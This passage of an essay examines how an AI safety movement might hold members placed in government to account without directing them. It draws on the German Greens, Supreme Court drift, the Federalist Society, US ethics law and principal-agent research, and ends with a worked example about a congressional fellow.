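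The resolution put the Greens at odds with their own government's official policy, though The Irish Times' *Greens compromise on bombing campaign* called it an important victory for Fischer. The Independent's *Vilified Green leaders demand pause in air strikes* noted that the party had left open whether the resolution bound him. NATO kept bombing without a pause until June, when Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces.

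The Bielefeld conference therefore failed to direct Fischer, but it worked much better as a way of holding him to account. He had to give his reasons to the people most hostile to them, the party found out how large the opposition was, and the text recorded what the party would not accept next. Roth had openly dissented and lost, but she still became co-chair of the party in 2001. But some opponents of the war left the party, which would have narrowed the gap between its ministers and its members even if nobody had changed their mind.

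The conference also came late, with members debating the war seven weeks after their ministers had accepted it. A foreign minister can defend his decisions in a public hall, but a legislative aide usually cannot disclose her advice to a senator, let alone explain in public why the senator rejected it.

### Justices who moved

American federal judges serve for life. A movement cannot rotate them out of office or lawfully instruct them, and they do not need to worry about their next job. A movement that wants a judge to keep his convictions has to choose carefully before the appointment or rely on something the judge will still care about afterwards.

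Republicans had reason to be dissatisfied with the justices they had chosen. Dorf (2010) recalls in *Becoming Justice Stevens* that, as a congressman in 1970, Gerald Ford began impeachment proceedings against the liberal justice William O. Douglas, and that five years later, as president, he had Douglas's seat to fill. Ford chose John Paul Stevens, who ended up leading the Supreme Court's liberals. By 1992 Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. Five of those eight voted that year to preserve the constitutional right to abortion, while the only Democratic appointee voted to end it.

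*Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined justices' votes and found that virtually every justice since the 1930s had moved to the left or the right, and that some had changed direction more than once. This contradicted a common belief that justices keep the firm outlooks they arrive with. President George W. Bush relied on that belief in 2005 when he assured the public that his nominee Harriet Miers would have the same philosophy in twenty years. The paper concluded that the law can change a good deal even when no justice leaves.

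They placed each justice on a left-right scale for each year, using a statistical model that infers positions from who votes with whom and lets a justice's position shift gradually. The scale has the same weakness as scores based on votes in Congress, which is that the questions change. Suppose a justice believes that police need a warrant to search a house but not a car. In 1975 lawyers ask the Court to require warrants for cars, and she votes with the conservatives. In 1995 they ask it to drop the requirement for houses, and she votes with the liberals. The model may record a move to the left, though her views have not changed.

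Stevens said that the Court had moved around him. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report* describes the same general argument from the law professor David Strauss. It also mentions a more personal theory, that Sandra Day O'Connor moved toward the centre while her fellow conservative Antonin Scalia was disparaging her opinions. The statistics alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the changing Court does not easily account for Harry Blackmun, whom President Nixon appointed as a conservative and who was the Court's most liberal member when he retired in 1994.

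### Executive experience as a predictor

The law professor Michael Dorf proposed that presidents could have predicted which justices would change by looking at whether they had worked in the federal executive branch. Among Republican appointees since Nixon, he wrote in *Does Federal Executive Branch Experience Explain Why Some Republican Supreme Court Justices* (2006), "those who lack such experience evolve", while those who have it do not.

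By then there were twelve such justices, half of them with executive experience. Ten had a record to judge, since John Roberts and Samuel Alito had only just joined the Court. Four of the ten (Warren Burger, William Rehnquist, Scalia and Clarence Thomas) had executive experience and stayed conservative. By Dorf's account, the other six lacked it and evolved. If four of the ten were bound to stay conservative and experience had no effect, a perfect match would occur by chance once in 210 times. The match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because Dorf was explaining results he already knew. Someone who tried fifty unrelated traits, each shared by four of the ten, would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

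Dorf himself soon doubted the claim, writing in *Why Do Some Republican Supreme Court Justices "Evolve" While Others Don't?* (2007) that the Court's latest term had weakened it. Later appointments are a fairer test, and the results are mixed. Roberts had worked in the Reagan and first Bush administrations, and in 2012 he cast the deciding vote to uphold President Obama's health insurance law. Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh both had executive experience, and Amy Coney Barrett had none. Barrett has disappointed conservatives more often than Kavanaugh, as Dorf's rule would predict, but so has Gorsuch.

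Even if the pattern is real, it has more than one possible cause. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Court's 'Right' Track* summarizes an article by Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for *The New York Times*. She observed that Republican appointees from outside Washington had tended to drift left, while those who already worked there did not. Perhaps newcomers were more open to the influence of a new city. Selection would produce the same result, because colleagues already know what a lawyer who has worked for a Republican president thinks and how he takes criticism.

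A third possibility is that the earlier job changed them. *Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* reports a clear correlation between justices' service in the executive branch and their support for it in votes on presidential power from 1942 to 2007. It argues that service itself may teach deference to the president. If so, experience in government predicts loyalty to presidential power, which a movement may or may not want.

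### The Federalist Society

Law students at Yale and the University of Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982 because they felt outnumbered by liberals. It organizes debates at law schools and meetings for practising lawyers and judges. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles attributes much of its success to restraint. The Society does not file lawsuits, endorse candidates or take official positions, so libertarians and religious conservatives who disagree about policy can both belong. It also invites liberals to argue with its members. Foundations such as the John M. Olin Foundation funded the Society for years without demanding quick results.

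The Federalist Society does not formally nominate anybody, but its members have helped to choose judges from inside government since the Reagan administration. They have read one another's writing and heard one another argue for years, so they can judge a candidate on much more than an interview. When George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, his White House counsel, to the Supreme Court in 2005, many conservative lawyers objected that nobody had seen her work on constitutional questions. She withdrew within a month, and Bush chose Samuel Alito, who had a long record as an appeals judge. Conservatives had learned to distrust personal assurances about nominees after David Souter, whom Bush's father appointed in 1990 with little on record, became a reliable liberal vote.

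In 2016 Donald Trump published lists of people he might appoint to the Supreme Court, which Leonard Leo, then the Federalist Society's executive vice-president, helped to compile. Gorsuch was on a 2016 list, and Trump added Kavanaugh and Barrett in November 2017, before he appointed them. Don McGahn, the White House lawyer in charge of choosing judges, joked that Trump had not outsourced the job to the Society, since McGahn was a member himself.

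Vetting ends when the Senate confirms a judge, but the Federalist Society's influence continues. The political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky, in *Ideas with Consequences* (2015), describes the Society as a network whose members share beliefs about the law and carry them into positions of power. She traced arguments that members had developed into Supreme Court opinions on gun rights, campaign spending and the limits of federal power. She also describes the network as an audience for judges, who speak at its dinners, hire its younger members as clerks, and know that people they respect will read their opinions and praise or criticize them.

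In *The Company They Keep* (2019), Neal Devins and Lawrence Baum argue that Supreme Court justices, although they cannot be dismissed, still want the respect of the educated people around them. In the 1970s and 1980s most prominent law professors and journalists were liberal, and a Republican appointee without firm views could win their approval by moving left. Conservatives called this the "Greenhouse effect", after the reporter Linda Greenhouse. The Federalist Society gave later appointees another audience to please. In the accountability experiments described earlier, people shifted toward the views of an audience they knew, and a justice may know this audience for forty years.

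*Actors in the Judicial Process* offers some evidence that the audience matters as well as the vetting. It compares justices associated with the Society with other Republican appointees, and finds that the others typically drifted left, while those associated with the Society did not and usually drifted right. Vetting could explain why they started out conservative, but not why they became more so after joining the Court. The study attributes the change to group polarization, the tendency of people who already agree to become more extreme when they talk mostly to one another.

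If that is correct, the Society changed the direction of drift rather than stopping it, and conservatives had little reason to complain. Insiders in another movement who had a close circle of like-minded friends might likewise become more hard-line than the members outside government.

### Why the method may not travel

The evidence covers only the justices with close ties to the Society, seven by the usual count. All of them served while the two parties were growing further apart, a trend that Devins and Baum themselves stress. A conservative justice appointed in 2006 would have had mostly conservative friends even without the Society. Presidents also chose justices more carefully after Souter, as the network was growing, so the Society's own effect is hard to measure.

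The method also had unusual advantages. A candidate for the Supreme Court has often written hundreds of opinions as a lower-court judge, which gives far more evidence of their views than the few essays a 28-year-old fellow may have written. Life tenure lets a judge disappoint the president without losing the job, while a Senate aide needs her boss's approval more than her friends'. The movement has also been well funded. In 2021 a Chicago businessman, Barre Seid, gave his company, worth about $1.6 billion, to a trust that Leo controlled, a gift that became public in August 2022.

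An audience that cares about a judge's method can keep him faithful to it and still dislike the results. In June 2020 Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the opinion in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which held that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees. He reasoned from the wording of the law, the approach that the Federalist Society's members had championed for decades. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and former Supreme Court clerk, said the decision marked the end of the conservative legal movement. Two years later Gorsuch was one of five justices, all with ties to the Society, who overturned the constitutional right to abortion.

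The most serious break has been with President Trump. On 28 May 2025 a federal trade court ruled that Trump had exceeded his powers by imposing tariffs under an emergency law, and one of the three judges was his appointee. The next day Trump complained on social media that the Society had given him "bad advice" on judges and called Leo a "sleazebag". Leo replied that he was grateful to Trump for transforming the courts. In July the Senate voted 50 to 49 to confirm Emil Bove, formerly one of Trump's criminal defence lawyers, as an appeals judge. Several conservative lawyers had opposed the nomination because they thought it rewarded personal loyalty.

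In February 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled against the tariffs, six to three. Roberts wrote the main opinion, and Gorsuch and Barrett voted with him. Trump, who had appointed Gorsuch and Barrett, saw their votes as defection and attacked them publicly. But Steven Calabresi, one of the Society's founders, had signed a brief on the winning side. He thought the two justices had applied the limits on government power that the Society's members had been defending since before Trump entered politics.

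## How an AI safety organization can hold insiders to account

Gorsuch and Barrett owed neither President Trump nor the Federalist Society any votes in return for their appointments. A congressional aide or agency expert has far less independence than a judge, but she too works for her employer and the public, so the AI safety organization that trained her or paid for her fellowship has no right to tell her what to do in office.

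A sponsoring organization may still ask an insider what she thinks about strategy and why, including whether she still favours a moratorium on training more powerful systems and, if not, what changed her mind. It may not ask her to add a clause to a bill, delay a memo or report what a senator said in a meeting. A question can become an instruction when the organization controls something she wants. For example, "Why do you support the reporting rule?" sounds like a warning when it comes from someone who will decide next month whether to renew her stipend.

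### What the law allows

Section 209 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for anyone but the government to pay or add to an executive branch official's salary as compensation for her official work (OpenJurist, *18 USC 209*). Both the payer and the recipient are liable, so an organization that topped up an AI expert's government salary would be breaking the law. The section does not cover officials who serve without pay, or "special government employees", whom the government hires for no more than 130 days a year.

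In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the section did not cover lump sums that Boeing had paid to five executives before they became government employees. Under current ethics regulations, though, if a former employer makes a special payment of more than $10,000 to someone on her way into government, then for two years she generally has to stay out of matters to which that employer is a party.

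Section 208, on conflicts of interest, bars an executive branch official from working on a particular matter, such as a contract or a regulation aimed at one industry, if she knows that it would affect her own finances. The ban also covers the finances of her spouse, an outside employer, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has arranged a future job. Because the ban concerns money, a campaign group's hope for a moratorium would not normally count, but a grant that her agency might award to the group would.

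Bribery law covers Congress as well as the agencies, so it is a crime to offer a senator or a researcher on loan to the government anything of value to influence an official act.

eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) limits which institutions may lend staff to agencies. A nonprofit generally qualifies only if one of its principal functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities, and the borrowing agency must certify that it qualifies. A policy research centre may meet this test, but a campaign group probably would not. The person on loan must have worked in a career position at the lending institution for at least 90 days. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended by two more, and all the parties sign a written agreement before it begins.

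The lending institution may end the assignment at any time, where possible with 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons, and the assignment ends automatically if the institution dismisses the person. A sponsoring organization can therefore lawfully recall an insider whose work displeases it. Recalling her over a policy disagreement would come close to instructing her, and because she knows she can be recalled, the unspoken threat might influence her just as much. The organization can remove the threat by promising in the written agreement to end the assignment only for reasons such as misconduct or lack of funds.

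Such loans are common. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal unit that tests whether government programmes work, has borrowed people from dozens of nonprofits and universities. The federal personnel office, OPM, plans to borrow designers and engineers from nonprofits to modernize its software. But the Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* (2026) requires contractor staff at the department's laboratories to get the Secretary's approval for any assignment to the White House or Congress, whoever pays for it.

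Section 209 does not apply to Congress, which has its own rules. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) prohibits private support for a member's official work, in money or in kind. In a 1990 letter to members, the committee explained that the commission behind the ban wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial funds. Fellows are an exception if their programme mainly benefits their own education and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The office must not give a fellow duties that would benefit her sponsor, directly or indirectly, other than by broadening her knowledge. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist may work for the Science Committee while her drug company keeps paying her, provided that she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

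This rule is harder to apply to a cause. An AI safety group would earn no money from a law on incident reporting, but it might get something it had campaigned for. The House Ethics Committee would have to decide whether that is an indirect benefit, and it encourages members to seek its guidance before taking part in a fellowship programme. In the 1990s its investigators criticized an arrangement in which a paid employee of an outside organization had regularly advised Newt Gingrich and his staff on policy. They brought no charge because the arrangement had already ended, but they warned members to be cautious about using outside resources.

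Fellows whom the House does not pay are not its employees, so it cannot easily enforce its rules against them. The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices require these fellows to follow the rules anyway. The Senate has its own rules, so a sponsoring organization that places people there needs separate advice.

In Britain, the Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government of the day impartially. They may not accept benefits that people could reasonably see as compromising their judgment, or disclose official information without authority. An official who has raised concerns and still feels unable to carry out an instruction must resign. Special advisers, whom ministers appoint personally, need not be politically impartial, but they too work for the government.

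### Choosing people and leaving them alone

An organization that cannot direct its insiders can still choose whom to support. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks this can be enough (*The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, 2005). In what she calls the selection model of delegation, the principal puts its effort into choosing the agent well and does little monitoring. This works when the agent already wants to do roughly what the principal wants, for reasons of her own, and the principal has good information about those reasons. Mansbridge compares such a representative to a gyroscope, which keeps to its own direction.

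Close monitoring can also make officials' work worse. Mansbridge describes an experiment in which psychologists paid some people to solve puzzles and then stopped paying them. When the experimenter left the room, those people solved fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. She concludes that officials who already want to do good work tend to do it less well under tight control.

*A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2008) adds that choosing carefully is most efficient when agents face unpredictable decisions, have to act flexibly and are hard to monitor, all of which is true of a legislative aide. But the paper is about voters, who can vote a representative out, and *Against Accountability* (Mansbridge 2010) expects them to do so when they and the representative no longer agree. A sponsoring organization can't replace an aide and can only decline to support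 her next job.

The selection model fails when the organization knows too little about the people it chooses, which is likely with young applicants. It also fails when the organization selects for the wrong thing. An applicant may fully share the aim of preventing an AI catastrophe but have no settled opinion on a moratorium, so nobody can predict what she will advise on a reporting bill. Finally, the model fails when the job changes people, as it changed Lieberman's foremen. An organization should therefore rely less on selection when it sends people to an agency that its own members are fighting.

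The Horizon Institute for Public Service selects mainly for ability. Its 2026 call for applicants, reproduced by Binghamton University, puts attitude, abilities and knowledge ahead of formal credentials. It has also recruited on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe. In its post there, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon offers ten weeks of part-time training, mentors and a network of policy professionals, and asks for a demonstrated interest in emerging technology. In 2025 it excluded lobbying and campaign work from the smaller career grants it offered. An older programme, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Health Policy Fellows, requires fellows to commit all of their time to it, according to its *FAQs*, which leaves little room for outside advocacy.

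Because Horizon takes no policy positions, it has no basis for asking a fellow to defend her opinion of a moratorium. An organization that campaigns for a moratorium has more reason to ask, but it runs a greater legal risk if it also pays her. A movement can avoid this risk by having a neutral body pay for placements while another organization, which controls none of the money, invites insiders to discuss strategy.

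### Police patrols and fire alarms

Even well-chosen people need some checking. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguish two ways Congress oversees agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress, on its own initiative, examines samples of an agency's work for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when something goes wrong, then looks into the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that fire-alarm oversight is usually more efficient for Congress.

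A sponsoring organization has no lawful way to run police patrols, meaning routine checks on an insider's work. Reading her memos or asking for weekly reports would expose confidential work and make the organization look like her supervisor. It can set up fire alarms, or warnings prompted by public information such as bill texts, hearings, recorded votes and published rules. Former colleagues and journalists may also notice problems. The organization could name one person to receive complaints, preferably someone with no say over anybody's funding.

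Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that anyone who reports on an official has an opportunity to mislead, so the listener needs to know whether that person also has a motive to. A rival group that competes for the same donors gains from calling an insider a sell-out, and so does a company that wants her to stop working on a bill.

*Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann 1996) shows that political control becomes uneven when outside information flows unevenly. Members of a movement will notice a weak clause in a published bill, but they are unlikely to notice that a useful bill died in committee because an insider held out for too much. The organization would often hear that insiders had conceded too much and almost never that they had conceded too little.

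*Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2014) explains how such pressure can make a loyal agent behave worse. The principal cannot see which choice is right, so it judges the agent by whether she makes the choice it expects from a good agent. She then has a reason to make that choice even when she knows it is wrong.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 insiders are still loyal to the movement's aims and 20 have stopped caring about them. The 20 always recommend compromise. The loyal 80 recommend whatever is best for the movement, which is compromise half the time. So 60 insiders recommend compromise, 40 of them loyal, and 40 recommend holding out, all of them loyal. A member of the base who hears an insider recommend compromise should lower her estimate that he is loyal from 80% to 67%. If he recommends holding out, she should raise it to 100%.

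If an organization withdraws support from insiders who look less loyal because they recommend compromise, loyal insiders will learn to recommend holding out even when compromise would be better, and the movement will lose the advice it wanted from them. Gersen and Stephenson say an agent panders when she picks the popular policy against her own judgment, and postures when she picks a bold policy that she thinks is probably worse. They suggest limiting accountability for some decisions or adding a separate overseer. A sponsoring organization can do something similar by asking how an insider reached her view, as in experiments on process accountability, and by keeping her answers from whoever decides on funding.

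### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of views at entry, revisited yearly | Separates selection from later change | Insiders may defend old answers | Low, unless a funder holds it |
| Anonymous surveys of insiders and base | Measures the gap, whichever side moved | Few insiders, so answers are traceable | Low |
| Private forums | The base hears reasons instead of guessing | Leaks and pressure to conform | Moderate to high |
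| Resignation conditions written by the insider | Guards against gradual concessions | She may leave when staying would help | Low, if only she can invoke them |
| Guaranteed job on leaving | Weakens career incentives | Money, and suspicion of a payoff | High in the executive branch |
| Outside campaign free of insiders' approval | Keeps the bolder demand alive | May embarrass insiders | Low, if it receives no inside information |

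A **statement of views** should consist of questions that the insider answers every year, with the wording unchanged. For example, she could rate her support for a halt from 0 to 10, estimate the chance that a reporting law would make a halt more likely, and describe what would change her mind. She should date her first answers. To avoid feeling bound to defend them, she can give her new answers each year before she rereads the old ones. She could keep the statement herself or leave it with a university researcher. The organization's staff and some ordinary members should answer the same questions, since their views may be changing too.

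**Anonymous surveys** are hard to keep anonymous when a movement has only a few dozen insiders. If only one of them works at the Commerce Department, asking where people work will identify her. For sensitive questions, pollsters can use randomized response, in which each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" then reveals what that person thinks. Suppose 26 of 40 insiders answer "yes" when asked whether the movement's main demand is a mistake. About 20 of those answers would be due to the coin, leaving about 6 from the other 20 people, or 30%. But the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from near zero to 60%. An ordinary survey run by a trusted outsider, with no questions about people's jobs, would be more useful if insiders were willing to answer honestly.

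**Private forums** let insiders explain their disagreements with the base in person. Mansbridge thinks officials should usually be open about their reasons and the facts behind them, but less open about negotiations. The Supreme Court, for example, deliberates in secret but publishes its reasons. Insiders in a forum could likewise discuss why they prefer reporting rules without describing any meeting. They need a blanket rule against discussing unpublished work, because an insider who refused to answer only when something was happening would reveal that it was.

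An insider who attends the forum should tell her supervisor. The organization should also invite members who disagree with one another, so that insiders cannot fit their answers to a single view. Mansbridge wants such exchanges to inform both sides, so members should be able to tell insiders what they are missing. A free dinner for congressional insiders is a bad way to hold a forum, because hospitality can cause legal trouble. According to the House Ethics Committee's summary of the gift rules (2026), House staff may accept some gifts connected with outside activities, including some fellowship programmes, but only if nobody offered or improved the gift because of their House position.

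Resignation conditions work best when they are specific. An insider might write that she will leave if her office tells her to hide safety test results from Congress. She alone should decide whether that has happened, because an organization that could announce that her condition had been met would have a means of controlling her. She should also revise the conditions each year, because Gersen and Stephenson warn that agents who want to look competent may persist with a policy after the evidence has turned against it.

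**A guaranteed job** would give insiders somewhere to return to, which most Green deputies lacked. It would cost only $350,000 a year if 35 fellows finish each year, a fifth of them use the guarantee, and each stays for six months on a salary of $100,000 a year. The promise must not depend on anything the insider does in government, or it becomes a reward for official acts.

Even an unconditional promise of a job has legal consequences in the executive branch. Section 208 treats the financial interests of an organization that has promised an official a job as her own, so she may have to withdraw from matters that affect its finances. A university with no stake in her work is a safer future employer than the group that campaigns on AI. House rules also require highly paid staff to report agreements about future jobs to the Ethics Committee.

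An outside campaign should have its own staff and budget, and nobody who manages placements should vote on its demands. The Greens kept deputies off the party executive for a similar reason. Insiders may tell campaigners in general terms that they think a demand is unwise, but they should not be able to veto it. A campaign that needs its insiders' approval could easily start asking for less, as wilderness leaders seem to have done in the Carter years.

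### A reporting bill and a moratorium campaign

Suppose an organization campaigning for a moratorium also pays the stipend of a fellow, Ana, who works for a House committee. The committee asks her to help draft a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous incidents to a federal agency within 15 days.

Before she starts, the committee asks the House Ethics Committee whether her sponsor's campaign bars her from this work. If it does, she works on something else. That risk is a good reason for campaigning organizations to let somebody else pay for fellows. This example assumes that the Ethics Committee has no objection.

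In March the organization publishes an article calling the bill a distraction. Ana's supervisor is annoyed and asks whether she knew about it. She can truthfully say no, because the campaign does not consult her.

In April the campaign director meets Ana for coffee and asks whether the committee chair would accept a stronger amendment. Ana declines to answer and tells her supervisor about the question. The director should have asked the chair's office, as any other lobbyist would. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, and a charity that asks a legislative aide to support a change to a bill is lobbying, even if the charity pays the aide's stipend.

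In May the committee publishes a new version of the bill that drops a clause protecting whistleblowers. Some members assume that Ana didn't fight for it. She would have to stay silent whether or not she did, so they should infer nothing from her silence. They can ask the chair, who made the decision.

At the yearly review of views in June, Ana's support for a moratorium has fallen from 7 to 5. One reason is that the agency's director testified publicly that he had only four people who could enforce any new rule, and another is one she cannot discuss. Members can check the testimony and argue that four people could more easily enforce a halt on a handful of companies than read hundreds of incident reports. They cannot evaluate the confidential reason, so they should give it little weight. Her stipend continues, as it would have if her score had risen to 9.

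| | May say | May ask | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own view of strategy in general terms; anything already public | The base for evidence; her supervisor for other work | To share drafts or vote counts; to change the bill for her sponsor |
| The organization | That the bill is too weak, in public or to the committee | Ana for her reasons; the chair for a stronger bill | To tie her stipend to the bill; to use leaked drafts; to soften its campaign for her sake |

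Ana's duty to the committee would be the same if government had made her more radical. If she came to believe the bill would do harm, she could tell her supervisor, ask for other work or resign, but she could not stall the draft or leak it to the campaign.

### Covert influence and diluted demands

Critics of Horizon already suspect that donors influence policy through the fellows they fund, and they could say that any system for holding insiders to account would increase that influence. They would have a point even if nobody gave the insiders instructions, because the accountability experiments suggest that an insider who expects to explain herself each year to a group that favors a moratorium may move toward its position beforehand.

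Disclosure reduces this risk. The organization can publish its questions and its rules for forums, and insiders can tell their employers that they take part. Participation should be voluntary, and nobody who asks the questions should control a stipend or a future job. If an insider is handling a decision that directly affects the organization, it should hold its questions until the decision is public or she has left. The organization should not send her any message that it would be uncomfortable for her boss or a journalist to read.

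These rules do not remove the influence a funder gains by choosing whom to fund. A foundation that pays for many AI specialists affects which experts Congress hears from, even if it never speaks to those specialists again. Member offices choose whom to accept, and other interests fund fellows too, but a wealthy donor still has more influence than a poor one. The best remedies are public lists of who pays for whom and more government money for technical staff.

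Some members of the movement object that without control over insiders, they are paying to weaken their own demands. Engler and Engler, in *What's the problem with taking state power?*, take this worry seriously, although they welcome the left's return to electoral politics. They draw on John Holloway and David Graeber, who argued that movements seeking inside influence tend to tone down their radical vision, rely too much on official players and underestimate the risk of being co-opted by the bureaucracy.

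Controlling insiders would not solve this. Much of it would be illegal, and colleagues who learned that an aide took instructions from a campaign group would stop trusting her with anything important. Control also would not restore the influence that, in Hübert and colleagues' model, a group loses when a skilled person leaves it for government.

The organization does control its own budget, so if placements achieve too little after several years, it can spend the money on campaigning instead. That decision should rest on the results of the whole programme, because cutting off one fellow for her advice would punish her for official work. The organization can also limit how many leadership posts go to people who are in government or have just left it. None of this helps much if the donors prefer modest demands, in which case the outside campaign needs other donors.

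### When the base should change its view

The base should also be ready to change its own view, or it has little reason to ask insiders for theirs. The more likely insiders would be to give the same advice if it were wrong, the less weight the base should give it.

Suppose a member thinks there is a 30% chance that campaigning for a moratorium this year would sink the reporting bill and win nothing. An insider whose boss wrote the bill tells her it would. If insiders in that office would give this warning 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, she should raise her estimate only to 39%.

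Suppose the insider instead points to public statements in which several of the bill's supporters say they would abandon it if it became linked to a moratorium. If such statements would exist 80% of the time when the claim was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the member should raise her estimate from 30% to 63%. In this example, a reason that members can check should change her estimate far more than the insider's word.

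Several insiders who agree may be passing on a single opinion. If five people from that same office all said the bill would sink, the member would put the chance of that at 76% by treating them as independent witnesses. But they share a boss and talk to one another every day, so the right answer could be close to 39%.

Agreement among insiders is stronger evidence when they served in different offices and under both parties. It is also stronger when it comes from people who have left for jobs where the opinion doesn't benefit them, or who changed their minds against their career interests. A record of accurate predictions helps too, but only if the predictions were about the same kind of question.

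Members who expect public opinion to move can also accept an insider's facts about this year and keep their own strategy. The two sides then disagree about how opinion will change, and each can write down a dated prediction, such as how many legislators will have publicly endorsed a halt by the end of 2028.
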